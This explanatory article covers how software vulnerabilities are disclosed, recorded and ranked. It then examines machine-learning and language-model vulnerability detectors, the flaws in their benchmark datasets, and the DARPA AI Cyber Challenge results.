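# Machine Learning for Finding, Recording and Ranking Software Vulnerabilities

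## How software flaws are found, recorded and fixed

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce, for example by reading another person's files or running commands on a machine they do not own. Many vulnerabilities begin as ordinary programming mistakes, such as a missing length check, though plenty of programming mistakes do not affect security. Companies, volunteers and governments have built a system of private reports, public lists, severity scores and automatic alerts to get a fix onto every affected machine. Machine-learning systems now search code for flaws, help fill in the public lists, and estimate which flaws attackers will use.

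The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. A weakness here is a kind of mistake, and a vulnerability is one occurrence of it. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) draws the same distinction. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to cause harm. A zero-day is a vulnerability that its vendor has had no chance to fix, while a known vulnerability is one that somebody has disclosed, usually with a fix.

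### The life of one flaw

In an invented example, a volunteer maintains a small open-source library that shrinks pictures to thumbnails. Before opening a picture, the library calculates how much memory it will need. For some malformed files it calculates too little, and it writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. An online shop runs this library on photographs that customers upload with their reviews.

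CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a US coordination centre, divides what happens next into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The finder is a security researcher who notices in March that the library crashes on an odd file. So far this is a candidate finding, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has confirmed. She writes privately to the vendor, CERT/CC's term for whoever created or maintains the product, here the volunteer.

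This private route is called coordinated disclosure, in which the people who know about the flaw withhold the details until a fix ships or a deadline passes. If the volunteer never answers, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. In this case he answers, reproduces the crash and decides how urgent it is. The researcher sends him a proof of concept, which is code showing that the flaw can be exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* that researchers and vendors regularly exchange such code.

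The flaw now needs an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list that gives each disclosed flaw one identifier, made up of the prefix CVE, a year and a sequence number. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the list under contract to CISA. Before it began in 1999, the same flaw could have a dozen names, according to *CVE*, a trade-press explainer (Rijo, 2026). CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the identifiers, and there were more than 530 of them in August 2026. Most are software vendors that number the flaws in their own products. The CNA whose scope best fits the flaw gets the first chance to assign an identifier, and MITRE is the CNA of last resort. The volunteer is not a CNA, so he asks the company that hosts his code, which is one. If he had refused to ask, or if nobody could reach him, MITRE would have considered a request directly from the researcher.

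The CNA reserves an identifier, often weeks before anything becomes public, and has to decide how many vulnerabilities there are. The CVE Program counts the bad arithmetic and the memory overrun as one, because the overrun happens only when the arithmetic goes wrong. Every product that shares the library's code also shares its identifier, so one record can cover a very large number of exposed systems. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected and give the type or cause of the flaw. It should also name the fixed versions, but it need not list every affected product.

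In May the volunteer writes a patch and the researcher confirms that it works. In June the volunteer releases a new version with a public advisory. The CNA should publish the CVE record within 24 hours of disclosing the identifier, and must do so within 72. The flaw is now a known vulnerability. A CNA can later reject a record that turns out to be a duplicate or not a vulnerability, which happened 1,787 times in 2025 according to a count that Rijo cites.

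A bare CVE record is of limited use to software. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, builds on the CVE list, and its staff add a severity score, a weakness category and product names in a machine-readable form. A scanner, which is a program that compares the software installed on a system with a vulnerability database, may have nothing to match without a standard product name. In this case the record includes the name, so the shop's scanner finds the old version of the library and raises an alert.

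The alert carries a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current version, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and those from 9.0 upwards are critical. NVD scores only the innate characteristics of a flaw, leaving out whether anyone is attacking it and how a particular organisation uses the software. The score is therefore not a likelihood of attack, though people often read it as one, and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Where a vendor discloses a flaw but gives no details, NVD assumes the worst and assigns a 10.0, so some of the highest scores may reflect a lack of information about the flaw.

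The shop is no safer than it was in March until its engineers test the new version and install it. This step is called deployment, and CERT/CC's table of phases and roles assigns it to the deployer alone. It is also the slowest step. In a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, reported by CyberScoop, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as already under attack, down from 38%.

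### Exploitable, reachable, exploited

The shop's engineers may find the library in more places than they expected because of how companies now package software. A container image is a packaged file system that holds an application with the libraries and operating-system packages it needs, so the application behaves the same way on any machine. A container is a running copy of an image. A cloud-native application consists of many small services, each in its own containers, and a system such as Kubernetes starts, stops and replaces the containers. Each image carries its own copy of its libraries, so a fix to one library means rebuilding every image that contains it, including images whose builders never chose the library and got it along with something else.

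Suppose two of the shop's services contain the picture library. The photo service uses it to open whatever customers upload. The invoice service has the library only because it came with a bundle of operating-system packages, and no program there opens pictures. The scanner raises the same alert for both services.

The flaw is exploitable, as the researcher's proof of concept showed in the spring. (CISA uses "exploitable" to describe how easily an attacker could take advantage of a flaw, but here it means only whether an attacker could do so at all.) The flaw is reachable in the photo service, where a stranger can get a file to the flawed code, and unreachable in the invoice service. In June it does not count as exploited, because nobody knows of an attacker using it. In August a security company sees an attacker send malicious pictures to a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attacks.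 The flaw now counts as exploited, although no real victim has lost anything and the invoice service is as safe as before.

That last step follows CISA's own criteria. CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy. Active exploitation includes attempted attacks and successful attacks on honeypots, but not scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof of concept. The catalogue can therefore include flaws that have harmed nobody. It also leaves out zero-days that attackers are using until both an identifier and a remedy exist, so a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety.

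Exploited flaws are still a small minority. The KEV catalogue held 1,754 entries on 21 October 2026, according to Rijo, compared with more than 300,000 CVE records in total, about 82,000 of which had appeared since January. In *BOD 22-01*, a directive to federal agencies that it has since replaced, CISA estimated from data going back to 2019 that attackers had used less than 4% of known vulnerabilities. An organisation that fixes flaws in order of severity will therefore spend most of its effort on flaws nobody is attacking. Under the replacement directive, which CISA (2026) announced in June, agencies are to rank their patching by how exposed a system is, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers could automate the exploit and how much control it would give them. Other organisations also use a learned forecast, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), to decide what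 to patch first.

### Reading, analysing and fuzzing code

The researcher could have found the flaw in several ways that predate language models. The oldest is to read the code. A skilled reviewer can work out what a program should do and notice where it does something else, so people are good at finding errors of logic. Suppose the shop also lets any logged-in customer open any other customer's order. Nothing crashes and every line runs as written, so only someone who knows that orders are private would notice the mistake. Penetration testing, in which specialists simulate an attack on a running system, relies on similar understanding. Both methods are slow, and their results depend on who does the work. Hermann and colleagues add that penetration testers can overlook even simple issues that an automated tool would detect systematically.

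Static analysis examines code without running it. In the most common form, the tool follows data through the program to see whether input from an outside user, such as the text in a search box, can reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without being checked. Of the 246 analysers that Hermann and colleagues surveyed, 169 follow the flow of data in a similar way. Such a tool can cover a whole codebase before anyone has run it, but it has to approximate. For instance, if one item in a list came from an outside user, the tool may treat the entire list as suspect and warn about safe code. It also misses behaviour that is determined only when the program runs. In 240 of the 246 analysers, the author wrote the checks directly into the analyser's code, so the tool will probably miss kinds of mistake the author did not think of.

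Hermann and colleagues conclude that the vulnerabilities these analysers detect are rarely exploitable. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the papers they surveyed measured exploitability when evaluating its tool. The survey does clearly show that people who build analysers seldom check whether the vulnerabilities their tools detect are exploitable.

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Miller and colleagues proposed it in 1990. Early fuzzers sent more or less random data. Most modern ones are coverage-guided, meaning that they record which lines of code each input runs and try to increase the total number of lines run. The picture library is a good target because it takes a file from outside and fails visibly. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed important open-source projects continuously since 2016, and *Does Programming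 Language Matter?* (2026) credits it with helping to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs. OSS-Fuzz keeps each report private for 90 days or until a fix arrives.

A fuzzer cannot find flaws in code that its inputs never reach, and it tends to find fewer new bugs over time. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions across 878 projects in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*. They found a high detection rate early on, largely because many of the bugs existed before fuzzing began. Coverage kept rising afterwards. Yet GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports serious vulnerabilities in mature projects that had been enrolled in OSS-Fuzz for years. Fuzzing is also very unlikely to catch the shop's order-page mistake, because a program that returns the wrong customer's order keeps running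 normally.

It is hard to measure how narrow this makes fuzzing. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) examined 18,794 OSS-Fuzz bugs from projects that also had CVE records, and found that only 9.2% were of the same type as a recorded vulnerability in the same project. The paper presents this as a sign that fuzzers find a limited range of flaws. But the figure is a share of the bugs that fuzzing found, so it does not show what share of recorded vulnerabilities fuzzing would have missed. The CVE records are also incomplete. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that people rarely file CVEs for the security flaws among them. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from flaws that maintainers fixed without anyone filing a CVE.

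Two measures allow comparison of such different tools. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that the tool flags. If a program contains 50 vulnerabilities and a tool raises 40 warnings, 30 of them correct, its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. A tool can score high on one measure and low on the other. In *CASTLE* (2025), a benchmark for code analysers, CBMC had 100% precision but 12% recall. ESBMC had 62% precision and 35% recall, and Splint produced 1,027 false alarms.

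Calculating recall requires knowing every flaw in the program, which nobody does for real software. Researchers therefore use collections of labelled code or do not report recall at all. In the survey by Hermann and colleagues, 182 papers showed that a tool could find some vulnerabilities, while only 39 reported recall.

### Who can act first

Precision and recall matter differently to different people. Low precision is an immediate problem for a volunteer with little spare time, because he has to read each false alarm before he can dismiss it. An attacker who wants only one way in can tolerate very low recall.

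The same goes for knowledge of a flaw. The volunteer can use the researcher's report to find the lines to repair, but an attacker could use it to find the lines to target. Even the patch reveals something about the flaw, since anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. CERT/CC's guide says that knowledge of vulnerabilities can "increase adversarial advantage" if deployers have no means of protecting themselves. Keeping quiet does not solve the problem, because the shop cannot install a fix it has not heard of, and an attacker may find the flaw independently.

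According to older CISA figures, 42% of the known vulnerabilities that attackers used were exploited on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. Verizon reported a median of 43 days to patch, which suggests that defenders often patch too late, but the comparison is rough because the two sources cover different years and different sets of flaws. CISA now warns that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

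A system that finds flaws with less effort, or describes and ranks them better, could therefore help either side. It helps the shop if the volunteer learns of the flaw first and has time to write a fix, and the shop's engineers install that fix before anyone uses the flaw in an attack. It helps the attacker if any of those steps takes longer than building an exploit. The outcome depends on who can act on the knowledge first and how much effort that takes.

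## Classifiers trained on labelled code, and why their scores fell

Supervised learning offered an alternative to the hand-written checks that most static analysers depend on. A researcher collects thousands of functions (named blocks of code), labels each one vulnerable or safe, and trains a classifier, a program that learns from these examples how to label functions it has not seen. From 2018 onwards, papers reported classifiers that found most of the vulnerabilities in their test data with few false alarms. When other researchers tried the same methods on more realistic code, the scores fell sharply, for several reasons. Some of these still distort the tests that researchers give to language models in 2026.

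### Turning old fixes into examples

The labels usually come from old fixes. A CVE record often links to the commit (a saved set of changes to a project's code) that fixed the flaw. Dataset builders usually take every function the commit changed and label the old version vulnerable and the new version safe. They also label as safe the functions in the same files that the commit did not change. Nobody has to read any code, so the datasets can be very large. BigVul, which was built this way from CVE records, contains 188,636 functions, of which 5.78% are labelled vulnerable, according to *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023).

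The researcher must convert the code into numbers before the classifier can use it. One approach splits a function into tokens, which are its names, keywords and symbols in the order they appear, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Another represents the function as a graph, in which each point is a piece of code and the links show which piece runs next or uses a value that another piece produced. In the thumbnail library from the previous section, the line that calculates the memory size and the line that writes past the end might be forty lines apart, but a graph can link them directly. During training, the computer adjusts the classifier to label as many examples correctly as possible. The researcher then tests it on examples held back from training.

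### From Mozilla's imports to pre-trained models

Researchers were learning from past fixes well before deep learning. *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007) traced 134 security advisories for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, to the code that developers had changed in response. Of Mozilla's 10,452 components (a single file, or a source file together with its header), 424 had needed a security fix. The paper's tool, Vulture, looked for patterns in which files each component imported and which functions it called. Of the 14 components that imported one particular file, for instance, 13 had needed a fix. From patterns like this, Vulture picked out about half of the vulnerable components, and about two thirds of its picks were correct. Imports are useful for prediction because they show what kind of work a component does, and some kinds, such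 as running scripts from web pages, are riskier than others. The paper does not claim that the imports themselves cause vulnerabilities, and Vulture could not identify the specific flaw in a component it picked.

Later figures in the same paper partly support an idea that it dismisses as folklore, that components with past vulnerabilities will have more of them. Between January and July 2007, Mozilla made security fixes to 149 components, 81 of which had needed one before. Those 81 were about 19% of all previously fixed components, while less than 1% of the other components needed a fix in that period.

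*VulDeePecker* (2018) introduced deep learning to the task. It classified "code gadgets", small groups of lines, not necessarily adjacent, that all relate to one risky operation, such as a call to a library function. It also replaced most of the programmer's names with neutral ones to limit the vocabulary the network had to learn. No suitable dataset existed, so the project built one of 61,638 gadgets, of which 17,725 were vulnerable. Many of the gadgets came from SARD, a NIST collection that includes artificial test programs.

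A year later, *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) moved to graphs of whole functions from real projects, with people deciding which commits were about security. It reported average gains over earlier methods of 10.51% in accuracy and 8.68% in F1. F1 combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) took CodeBERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of code, and trained it further on labelled functions. LineVul could also rank the suspicious lines within a function. Its F1 was 160% to 379% higher than that of competing methods. When Croft and colleagues retrained it on BigVul, the most popular dataset, it reached 92% precision and 77% recall, which made the problem look close to solved on that dataset.

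### What rarity does to a score

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and 100 of them are vulnerable. A classifier with 90% recall finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 safe functions, it raises 495 false alarms. The developer gets 585 warnings, of which 90 are real, so the precision is about 15%.

On a set of 10,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, the same classifier finds 4,500 of the vulnerable ones and raises 250 false alarms, so its precision is about 95%. Its F1 is 92% on this set, compared with 26% on the project. About 45% of the functions in Devign's dataset are labelled vulnerable, a much higher share than in a real project. A classifier could get an F1 above 60% on that dataset by flagging every function.

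Accuracy, the share of functions labelled correctly, can be high even for a classifier that finds no vulnerabilities. On BigVul, labelling every function safe gives 94% accuracy.

### The same classifiers on real projects

Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, tested four published methods, including VulDeePecker and Devign, on code closer to what a developer would face. They collected 18,169 functions from the Chromium browser and the Debian version of Linux, 9.16% of them vulnerable, and also used Devign's dataset. When they ran the classifiers as originally trained, F1 was on average 73% lower than the papers had reported. They then retrained each one on the realistic data, 30 times with different random splits, and F1 was still 54% lower. VulDeePecker's precision fell from a reported 86.9% to 11.12%, and rose to 17.68% after retraining.

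Vulnerable functions are rarer in the Chromium and Debian set, which explains part of the drop. They make up about 9% of that set, compared with nearly a third of VulDeePecker's original examples. But 11% precision is still very poor, since flagging functions at random would achieve about 9%.

Chakraborty and colleagues could not get Devign's code, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description. Their version had an F1 of 57% on Devign's own dataset, compared with the 73% reported in the paper, and flagging every function would have scored higher. The rebuilt version may differ from the original in some way that matters. They also examined which parts of a function most influenced a classifier's prediction. In one case a classifier correctly flagged a function but relied on lines that had nothing to do with the flaw. Their own system, ReVeal, combined a graph model with more balanced training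 data. On Chromium and Debian it had 61% recall and 31% precision, meaning about two in three warnings were false, but it still beat the other four systems.

### Wrong labels and leaked answers

The recipe labels the old version of every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable. Suppose the volunteer's patch to the thumbnail library corrects the function that calculates the size, adds a parameter to three functions that use it, and tidies the spacing in a fifth. The recipe labels all five old versions vulnerable, although only the first was.

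Croft and colleagues read 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets and found many wrong labels, including some from commits that had never fixed a vulnerability. In D2A, which relies on keywords and a static analyser's warnings, 71% of the sampled labels were wrong. In the BigVul sample, about half of the functions that LineVul had seemed to flag correctly were not vulnerable. The safe labels are doubtful too, because a function counts as safe until somebody reports a flaw in it. A classifier that finds an unreported flaw is therefore scored as wrong.

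Estimates of label accuracy differ widely. Croft and colleagues judged 80% of the labels on Devign's vulnerable functions correct. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found 47% correct, and Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found 24%. The samples were small, between 50 and 100 functions, but chance cannot explain a gap that wide. Part of the disagreement is over what makes a single function vulnerable. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed lines were related to the reported flaw, and gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. Risse and colleagues accepted only the function that was the source of the flaw. Ding and colleagues also rejected a function if the flaw was spread over several.

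Repeated code causes a different problem, because a classifier can score well by remembering functions that appear in both the training data and the test data. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul were exact copies of training examples, as were 18.9% of those in another dataset, CVEfixes. VulDeePecker creates more duplicates by removing names, which makes snippets that differ only in their names identical. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 67% of its processed data were duplicates.

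Duplicates inflate some scores much more than others. Yadav (2025), in *R+R*, retested VulRepair, which writes fixes rather than finding flaws. Its accuracy fell from 44% to 9% when he removed the test examples from its training data. LineVul's score on D2A also fell by about four fifths without duplicates. But when Croft and colleagues removed the duplicates from BigVul, LineVul did just as well as before, so something else was keeping its BigVul score high.

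Answers can also leak when training and test data aren't separated by date. Most early papers split their data at random, so a classifier could learn from a fix made in 2019 and then be tested on a function from 2015. A developer who finds the same mistake in six places often fixes all six in one commit, and a random split can put some of them in the training set and the rest in the test set.

### PrimeVul

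Ding and colleagues built a dataset, PrimeVul, to remove as many of these faults as they could. They merged BigVul with three similar sets and removed the duplicates. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function the commit changed, or if the NVD description pointed to it. When they checked samples by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. Its training set comes from the oldest 80% of the commits and its test set from the newest 10%.

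StarCoder2, a language model for code with seven billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% when trained and tested on BigVul. The same BigVul-trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. The PrimeVul paper leads with this comparison, which is a little unfair because the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another. When trained on PrimeVul as well as tested on it, StarCoder2 scored 18.05%. Even the drop from 68.26% to 18.05% partly reflects the rarity of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's test set, where they make up less than 3% of the total.

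The paper also measures the share of vulnerable functions a classifier misses when it is tuned to raise false alarms on no more than 0.5% of the safe ones. This measure does not depend on how rare vulnerable functions are. StarCoder2 missed 69% on BigVul and 90% on PrimeVul, so rarity alone does not explain the drop in its scores. At the PrimeVul rate, it would find about 10 of the 100 vulnerable functions in the imagined project of 10,000 and raise up to 50 false alarms. Ding and colleagues tried giving the vulnerable examples more weight in training and pushing the two classes further apart in a smaller model's internal representations, but neither made much difference.

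PrimeVul also tests models on pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, with at least 80% of the text in common. A model is right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. StarCoder2 was right on 2.3% of pairs and called both versions safe in 88%. GPT-4, instructed to reason step by step, was right on 12.9%. Risse and Böhme had tried this a year earlier in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), where the best classifiers were barely better than chance at telling the two versions apart.

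Ding and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 did no better than random guessing seems too harsh, because GPT-4 could tell the two versions in a pair apart slightly. Random guessing got 22.7% of the pairs right and 24.7% exactly backwards, while GPT-4 got only 8.3% backwards. GPT-4 usually gave both versions the same answer, but when its answers differed, it was right about 61% of the time.

### Whether one function is enough to judge

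Ding and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own benchmark. The task may be impossible, because a function's own code doesn't always show whether it is vulnerable. For example, a function that divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program will crash if that number is zero, but only the code that calls the function shows whether that can happen.

Risse and colleagues found 81 papers on the subject in leading venues from 2020 to 2024, and 88% of them defined the task as judging whether a single function was vulnerable. Two of the researchers then spent more than 150 hours reading 300 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, Devign and a newer dataset, DiverseVul. They confirmed 151 as the source of a real flaw. In all 151 cases, a reader needed information from outside the function to know that it was vulnerable, most often about another function it called or the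 values it received. The researchers also tried to imagine, for each of 90 functions labelled safe, a surrounding program that would make it vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82.

If a function alone doesn't show whether it is vulnerable, the high scores must come from something else. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appears, ignoring the order of the code. It took 30 minutes on a laptop and got an F1 of 86% on BigVul, where the best published method had 96%. This is strong evidence that BigVul contains some superficial clue, and it is consistent with LineVul keeping its score after the duplicates were removed. The results on Devign and DiverseVul are much weaker evidence, because the classifier's F1 scores of 62% and 11% are about what flagging every function would get.

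Risse and colleagues also say there is no evidence that these classifiers can identify vulnerabilities in functions at all. This goes further than the reading exercise supports. The exercise shows that a reader usually cannot be certain from one function whether it is vulnerable, and this is probably right, since the two researchers agreed on it for 98% of the functions. But a classifier estimates probabilities, and a function that uses a length from its caller without checking it is more suspicious than one that checks it, even if neither is certain to be vulnerable. The study's rules also favour its result. When the missing check could have gone in either a function or its caller, the researchers counted only the called function as vulnerable, and such a flaw depends on the caller almost by definition.

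They suggest that a classifier could return no verdict, output the condition under which the function would be vulnerable, or take the rest of the project as input. The most demanding option is to produce a test case that demonstrates the flaw.

### Reasoning models on the same test

Models are still commonly tested on single functions, and *AEGIS* (2026) describes PrimeVul as the most rigorous benchmark of this kind. In the widest recent comparison, *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on six sets of pairs. The models got between 6% and 25% of the pairs right. On PrimeVul they got 7% to 18%, about the same as GPT-4 two years earlier. Giving GPT-5.2 a reasoning limit 32 times as long raised its score by two percentage points, which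 is within the noise for the 90 pairs they tried.

Across all the models and sets, F1 correlated closely with how often a model flagged both versions in a pair, and hardly at all with how often it got a pair right. GPT-5.2 had the best F1, or tied for it, on five of the six sets, but got only 8% to 12% of the pairs right on those five. On the largest set, it flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs.

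Cichoń and Dmitruk also subtract the pairs a model got backwards from the pairs it got right, so that guessing scores zero. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 on four of the six sets, but it also got more pairs backwards. By the corrected score, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 shared the lead with an average of only 11 points. Of the 68 models in the full study, 64 tended to give the same answer for a function before and after the fix.

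In an experiment that bears directly on the dispute over context, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of open models as they read code. On pairs of nearly equal length, the probe typically ranked the vulnerable version above the fixed one 78% of the time, while the written answers of six of those models scored 50% to 57% over all pairs. The text of a function therefore carries some usable information, but that information may not be about security. The probe mostly detected code that a fix had added, and it did little better than chance where the fix had removed code.

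Even with careful labelling, the length of the code can give away the answer. Fixes usually add a check, so the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs, and always picking the shorter one as vulnerable would beat every model in the study. Around one in ten of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels is also still wrong. Most of the pairs were public before the models came out, so the answers may have been in some models' training data. Newer datasets filter more strictly, but *Direction for Detection* (2024) reports that in one of them, CleanVul, better labels mean fewer examples. Some researchers now take their examples from vulnerabilities they can reproduce by running the program, which gives cleaner labels. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on the pairs, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

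Several groups have tried to raise scores on PrimeVul. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) gives the model selected code from outside the function and reports larger gains than earlier methods. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) has several agents debate each function, and reports an F1 of 51.51% for one of the rival systems it beats. That score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of vulnerable functions in the test set, because it would be a big advance on PrimeVul's full test set but worse than flagging every function on a balanced set of pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that the best published pair result on PrimeVul is 64%, from a group of agents that first writes down what the code is supposed to do. Without such help, no model in the published results they reviewed scored much above 22%.

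All of these scores come from the narrow task of judging functions in isolation, and the seven models compared did not include the newest ones. A low score on this task is poor evidence of how well a model would do if it could open the rest of the project and check a function's callers, as the agents in later sections can.

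## Language models joined to fuzzers: the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and Google's Big Sleep

Risse and colleagues' most demanding suggestion was that a classifier should produce a test case to demonstrate each flaw it reports. Since 2023, Google and the entrants to a US government competition have built systems that do roughly this. A language model proposes where a flaw might be and what input might trigger it, and the system runs the program on that input. A crash confirms a bug. If the program doesn't crash, the model can try something else, and no maintainer has to read the failed guess.

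### Guessing and running

Fuzzers are fast, but they work poorly when an input has to satisfy strict rules. Suppose the thumbnail library opens only compressed files. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random will mostly produce files that fail to unpack, and its coverage measurements won't show how close each file came to being valid. A language model can read the unpacking code, work out the format and write a valid file with a suspicious picture size. It will often be wrong about which sizes cause trouble, but each guess takes little time to test.

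For these tests, developers usually build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as it breaks a rule, such as by writing outside its own memory. Without a sanitizer, the library might overrun its memory and keep running, and the system would discard a correct guess.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the seven systems that reached the competition's final. Five passed the model's inputs to the fuzzer even when those inputs had failed, because an input that almost works may need only a small change. Three also sent the fuzzer's results back to the model, for example to show which code no input had reached yet.

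Models can also help before any fuzzing starts. A fuzzer needs a fuzz target, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test, and it can't reach code that no target calls. Google began using language models to write targets for OSS-Fuzz in August 2023, and this work later found a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library (Google, 2024).

Running the program is an imperfect check. It would miss the mistake on the shop's order page, which causes no crash. One flaw in the competition crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once rejected correct answers.

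### The final of August 2025

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. AIxCC used real open-source software. An earlier DARPA contest had used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). Forty-two teams entered AIxCC and seven reached the final. Each had built a "cyber reasoning system" to find and fix flaws without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the winner's patching component, teams could not intervene after deploying their systems.

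The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real projects, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand, drawing on old vulnerabilities, so that the answers would not be in the models' training data. A system had to search a whole project in a third of the scored challenges and examine a recent change in the rest. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits.

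An input that triggered a flaw earned one or two points and a working patch earned three to six, depending on speed. Systems could also earn up to a point for judging whether a static analyser's warning was correct. Linking the findings about one flaw correctly earned up to seven points, and a wrong link could lose as many. Inaccuracy also lowered a team's score slightly, with a loss of 6% of its points on a challenge if half its submissions there were wrong.

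DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. It gives the patching rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found. Some early accounts give lower percentages because DARPA first gave the total as 70. No single system came close to finding 54. NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* reports that Buttercup, the runner-up, found 28 and patched 19.

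DARPA also reports an average cost of about $152 per task, which it compares with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this figure as the cost of one success of any kind, including a verdict on a static analyser's warning, and puts total spending at $359,000. That implies about 2,360 successes, but the points in Zhang and colleagues' score table allow for at most about 700, at more than $500 each. The discrepancy could be explained if the $152 covered only the $82,000 that teams spent on language models, or if it counted repeated submissions. Either way, the cost per distinct planted flaw found was much higher, at about $6,600, partly because seven teams were paying to find the same flaws. None of these figures includes the cost of the two years of engineering.

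### What separated the teams

| Team | Points for finding | Points for patching | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom were on the winning team, attribute most of the gap to whether a system kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because of Wireshark, a network analyser whose test programs take up about a terabyte of disk space once built. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug was second at finding flaws but lost most of its patching points because of a bug in how its system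 submitted patches. Fewer than a third of Theori's patches were correct, and without the resulting accuracy penalty it would have come second.

This makes the ranking a poor guide to which techniques work best. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried ordinary fuzzing on the planted flaws under good laboratory conditions, for up to six hours per fuzz target. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often must follow more elaborate formats. Six of the competing systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed. Many of these were in challenges that pointed to a recent change, and reaching others required handling compression, text encodings or complicated file formats.

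The paper credits language models with most of this advantage. That is probably right, because three of the teams had added little else to basic fuzzing, but nobody reran the systems without the models. The same experiments also suggest that reliably combining ordinary fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have been enough to finish in the top three.

### What planted flaws can measure

The organisers planted the flaws, so they know how many there are to find and can measure recall directly. The 86% is the combined recall of seven systems on these 63 flaws. It is up from 37% at the semifinal a year earlier, where systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). Some of that rise may come from the change in projects and rules.

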